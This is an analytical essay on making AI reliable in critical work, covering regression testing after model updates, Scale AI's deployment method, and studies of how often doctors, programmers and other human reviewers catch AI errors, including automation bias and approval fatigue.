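An update can change a model's behaviour on tasks it used to do well, so old test results may not apply to the new version. By the 3/n rule, 300 representative tasks without a failure would show that the error rate is probably below 1%. That is enough to catch a serious decline, but re-establishing 99.9% reliability would take 3,000 tasks without a failure after every update.

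The tests also have to compare what agents do rather than how they word their replies. In Yagubyan's experiment, fewer than 5% of final replies matched word for word, even when the agents had used the same tools in the same order. A test that required identical wording would constantly raise false alarms, and staff would soon ignore it. Yagubyan recommends testing which tools an agent calls. For a payments agent, a company would also want to check the amount and the account number.

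## What human review adds and where it fails

Droege told Scale's staff in a memo that reliability in critical work depends on human intelligence. That covers the experts who write tests and training examples, the engineers who fit a system to one organisation's work, and the reviewers who approve or reject individual outputs. The evidence that each improves reliability differs greatly from group to group and is weakest for the reviewers, whom most organisations rely on to catch an AI's mistakes.

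### Experts who define a correct answer

According to TheWrap's *Scale AI CTO*, 12% of the people Scale pays to train models have doctorates and over 40% have master's or professional degrees. Their knowledge matters most where a model can't work out the right answer. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes tests in which AI models reviewed short pieces of code, each with one planted bug. Claude found every textbook bug, such as a mistake in the rule for leap years, on every run. When spotting the bug took specialist knowledge and the models had no written specification, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%. One function used the wrong method to estimate a rate, and in all five runs the AI raised a different concern and declared the code correct. Each experiment used only five functions, so the percentages are rough, but it is plausible that the AI reviewers missed bugs because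 they didn't know the rules the code broke.

Once an expert has written down a rule, software can apply it to thousands of cases. This takes little of the expert's time per case, but it also spreads the expert's mistakes. If a lawyer's answer key is wrong, engineers will adjust the system until it reliably makes the same error.

### What forward-deployed engineers do

Scale AI advertises for forward-deployed staff who build tools for testing AI and supporting decisions, and who often build the first usable version of a product. *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, an article by Mohamed from 4 November 2026, describes the method Scale uses with governments. It summarises a longer paper based on dozens of deployments.

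The work starts with five questions, which an agency can usually answer in one workshop: whether the data is sensitive, whether the work is specialised, whether somebody must be able to audit the decisions, how serious a mistake would be, and whether the system will still matter in 18 months. For translation or internal drafts, an ordinary product is usually enough. For most other government work, Mohamed recommends building at least part of the system.

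The engineers and the agency then go through six phases:

1. They define the use.
2. They collect typical, difficult and unusual test cases, and agree how to mark the answers before anyone tunes the system.
3. They measure how well a first version does and improve it.
4. They decide whether to go ahead.
5. They make the system robust enough for daily work and release it.
6. They maintain it.

During the third phase, the engineers normally change only what surrounds the model, such as its instructions, the documents it can look up, the tools it can use and the software that checks and retries its steps. A full run of the tests should take less than ten minutes so that they can repeat it after every change. If a tester makes the system misbehave, that attack becomes a permanent test. People still make the final decision on permits and benefits.

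Mohamed writes that improving the instructions typically raises the same model's score on such a test from about 70% to the high 80s or low 90s. That would remove roughly two thirds of the errors. However, engineers who keep revising a system against the same questions can fit it to those questions, so it may score lower on new cases. A score of 90% is also well below the 99.9% or more that many critical uses need.

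At the law firm Simpson Thacher, a private customer, senior lawyers helped design and test a tool for drafting side letters. Scale AI says the tests use provisions from the firm's own documents, with answers that the firm's lawyers have verified. It says the tests run again after every update. Each provision in a draft links to its source, and lawyers make every decision. An early estimate is that the tool could cut the time for a first draft by up to 50%.

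Scale AI's *Mayo Clinic + Scale* (2026) reports that Mayo Clinic doctors have spent an average of eleven more minutes with each patient since a Scale system began helping them review health records. Neither announcement gives error rates from before or after. Both are good evidence of what Scale offers and some evidence that it saves time, but they don't show that its engineers *ensure* reliability, as the memo claimed.

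#### How many people can do it

In January 2026 Droege, then Scale's chief executive, estimated that 3,000 to 5,000 people in the world could put AI into critical work in a way that delivers value. The figure is a guess. He introduced it with "I'm just going to pick a number", according to Semafor's *Scale AI CEO* (2026), and he was selling the services of some of those people.

If he was roughly right, the shortage would be serious. If a team of four needed six months for each system, 4,000 people could handle 2,000 systems a year worldwide. American federal agencies alone reported roughly 430 high-impact uses of AI in 2025.

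The number of forward-deployed engineers is probably growing. The Pragmatic Engineer (2025), in an update from November 2026, reports that job listings for them had quadrupled in a year. Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* predicts that companies will replace suppliers' engineers with permanent in-house teams. That would hurt Scale's sales, but the work would still depend on people.

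### How many mistakes reviewers catch

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to write small programs with an AI agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code had a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of these 71 tasks (39%).

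In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more than run the compulsory checks, but often they only reran the example supplied or asked the agent to look over its own work. One program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect, because the balance should have been zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence that revealed the program's defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

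In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no difference. The catch rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, so a different set of defects could have produced a very different average.

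In the earlier tax example, the firm needed a reviewer who caught 60% of mistakes to break even. If the reviewer caught 39%, the firm would lose about $210 per return.

#### Doctors with AI advice

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors in dermatology. Each answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their mind. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts imply the following:

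| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Cases | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

The AI was wrong in 92 cases, and the doctors ended up with the right answer in 31 of them, about a third. In all 31, the doctor had already been right before seeing the AI's answer.

The AI's sources made a big difference. When the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. The samples are small, but the gap is too wide to be chance.

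Training doctors to question AI does not solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group's leading diagnosis was correct 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% in the group with unaltered recommendations. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the doctors given flawed recommendations were right on only about 62% of the cases with errors.

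### Automation bias

Automation bias is psychologists' term for undue trust in a machine's output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake it causes: errors of commission, such as when a doctor prescribes the wrong dose because the AI suggested it, and errors of omission, such as when a doctor overlooks a tumour because the AI didn't flag it.

Expertise helps reviewers catch AI errors, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

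Trusting an accurate system is often sensible, and it then does little harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists made 5,264 assessments with help from an AI built for lung pathology. The AI was wrong in only 120 of them. Accuracy improved with the AI in 477 assessments and worsened in 32. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial of a chatbot in ordinary medical practice. Researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying the AI's assessments into their notes and found none.

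#### Why rare errors are harder to spot

People watching for rare events miss a larger share of them as the events become rarer and as the shift goes on, a pattern that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes as well documented. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people labeling data missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the items were targets.

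A second or third reviewer doesn't necessarily help. If each of three people independently misses 60% of errors, a majority vote will miss about 65%. More judgements also led to more misses in the labelling experiment. If any one reviewer could stop the output, only the 22% of errors that all three miss would get through, but reviewers would also stop more correct work.

This means a better model can make its reviewers worse at catching errors. Suppose a model is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so 2% of all outputs are wrong and get through. A new model is wrong only 1% of the time, but its reviewers have grown used to good work and catch only half of its errors, so 0.5% of outputs are wrong and get through. The rate of uncaught errors falls by a factor of four, rather than the factor of ten the company might have expected if reviewers still caught 80%.

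Experiments may therefore overstate how many errors people catch in daily use. The Pakistani doctors who received planted errors saw one in half of their cases, and the Python programmers saw visible or hidden defects in two thirds of their tasks. On the other hand, a missed error would have harmed nobody, and one programmer admitted to checking less because the tasks felt unimportant.

### More output than people can read

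Careful review takes time. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't, although some of the extra time probably went on the repair. At 10.8 minutes each, 20 tasks a day take 3.6 hours. If agents triple the number of tasks, spending the same time on each takes almost 11 hours.

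A tripling is realistic, because OpenAI's research organisation already uses 3.1 days of agent work for every day of work by a human researcher, according to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*.

In public software projects, review already seems to be falling behind. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examines 33,596 changes that AI agents proposed to popular projects. About 39% of the changes had a recorded review, and only about 16% had one that involved a person. Some maintainers probably read changes without commenting, so the true share is higher. But *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with programming agents, suggests that skipping review is risky, because the agents rarely signalled uncertainty and users typically caught errors only when they inspected the work.

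Systems that are about equally accurate can need different amounts of human review, which a buyer who compares only accuracy would miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76% reliability required people to review 39.2% of one system's cases but only 29.6% of the other's. Over 10,000 cases, the second system would need 960 fewer reviews.

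#### Time and authority

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) argues that people can intervene effectively only if they have the opportunity, ability and resources to stop or override the system. For example, a bank employee who must review 60 of an AI's loan decisions an hour, and explain to a manager every one she rejects, has one minute for each and a strong reason to agree with the AI. She will prevent very few mistakes, even though the bank can say that a human approves every loan.

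Time pressure may also make mistakes larger. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 38 of 560 assessments, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement, while good advice corrected a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make the experts follow bad advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates were further from the truth than without time pressure.

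Agents add a further problem by asking for permission so often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. The paper also argues that people who leave work to AI gradually lose the skills they need to judge that work.

### What helps reviewers

A randomised trial supports showing reviewers how reliable an AI's advice is likely to be. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested 72 doctors on six cases, with planted errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other AI models rated the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest.

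The trial probably overstates the benefit in practice. People had planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. When a model makes its own mistake, other models often make the same one, so the light could be green despite the error.

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces undue trust, according to the research that *Trusting the Tool* reviews. The reviewer then has to do the task as well as check the AI's answer. That extra work may be worthwhile for a cancer diagnosis, but it would defeat the purpose of using AI for an invoice.

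Explanations can increase undue trust in an AI's answer, but they reduce it if checking the answer is much easier than doing the task. A lawyer at Simpson Thacher can quickly compare a clause with its linked source, but the link helps less in deciding whether an older deal would have been a better model for this investor.

Managers can measure the catch rate by planting known errors in the AI's work, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. If reviewers find 80 of 100 planted errors, the catch rate for errors like these is probably between 72% and 88%. If the rate falls, managers can give reviewers a break or change the shift. Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but they only show the catch rate for the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant.

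Feedback may help too. The Python programmers fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen their results. Their extra checks were better aimed, though no more frequent. Practice may explain part of the gain. A visible failure seemed to sharpen attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 if a task without defects came in between. The second group had only six people, so this result is tentative.

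Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who gain nothing from approving the output. These ideas come mostly from research on older kinds of automation, and companies still need to test how well they work with agents. Reviewers may not welcome them, since early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

### Will better models replace reviewers?

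Many people expect the human role to shrink as models improve, and medical trials give good evidence for this. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes two trials, from 2025 and 2026, in which AI helped doctors, but doctors using AI did not clearly beat AI alone.

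In the dermatology study, too, doctors made the AI's answers worse on average. The AI was right in about 88% of cases, and the doctors who used it were right in 83%. A human check therefore doesn't always add safety. But all of these trials used written questions or cases in which somebody had already picked out the relevant facts, which a doctor with a real patient has to find.

AI can also review other AIs' work. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the best AI code reviewer caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before accepting a change. It also caught 64.2% of the bugs found only afterwards, which is impressive because the projects had let those bugs through. But it missed more than a third of these later bugs, and nobody can count the bugs that neither people nor AI have found.

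Automatic review also wastes people's time with false alarms. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that programmers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Some of the rejected suggestions may have been right, but someone had to read them all.

The evidence on finished code is mixed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that accepted changes from agents led to bugs less often than accepted changes from people, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the four periods compared. But in *SWE-chat*, code written almost entirely by agents introduced security weaknesses at 3.8 times the rate of code written by people alone.

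The usual reply is that people must still decide which errors are acceptable. A better model can make fewer mistakes, and another model can estimate the harm each mistake does. But suppose a hospital could halve its waiting times by accepting one extra missed tumour in every 10,000 scans. Test results can't settle whether it should, because the answer depends on how much risk patients ought to bear for faster care, and the people who decide should be answerable to those patients.

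This reply is right, but it justifies a much smaller role for people than reading every output. A hospital board can set a limit once and revise it each year, and experts can turn it into tests that run automatically. Where an AI is measurably more accurate alone than with a reviewer, the hospital may do better to have its doctors stop approving each answer and instead write those tests, audit samples and handle the cases the AI declines.
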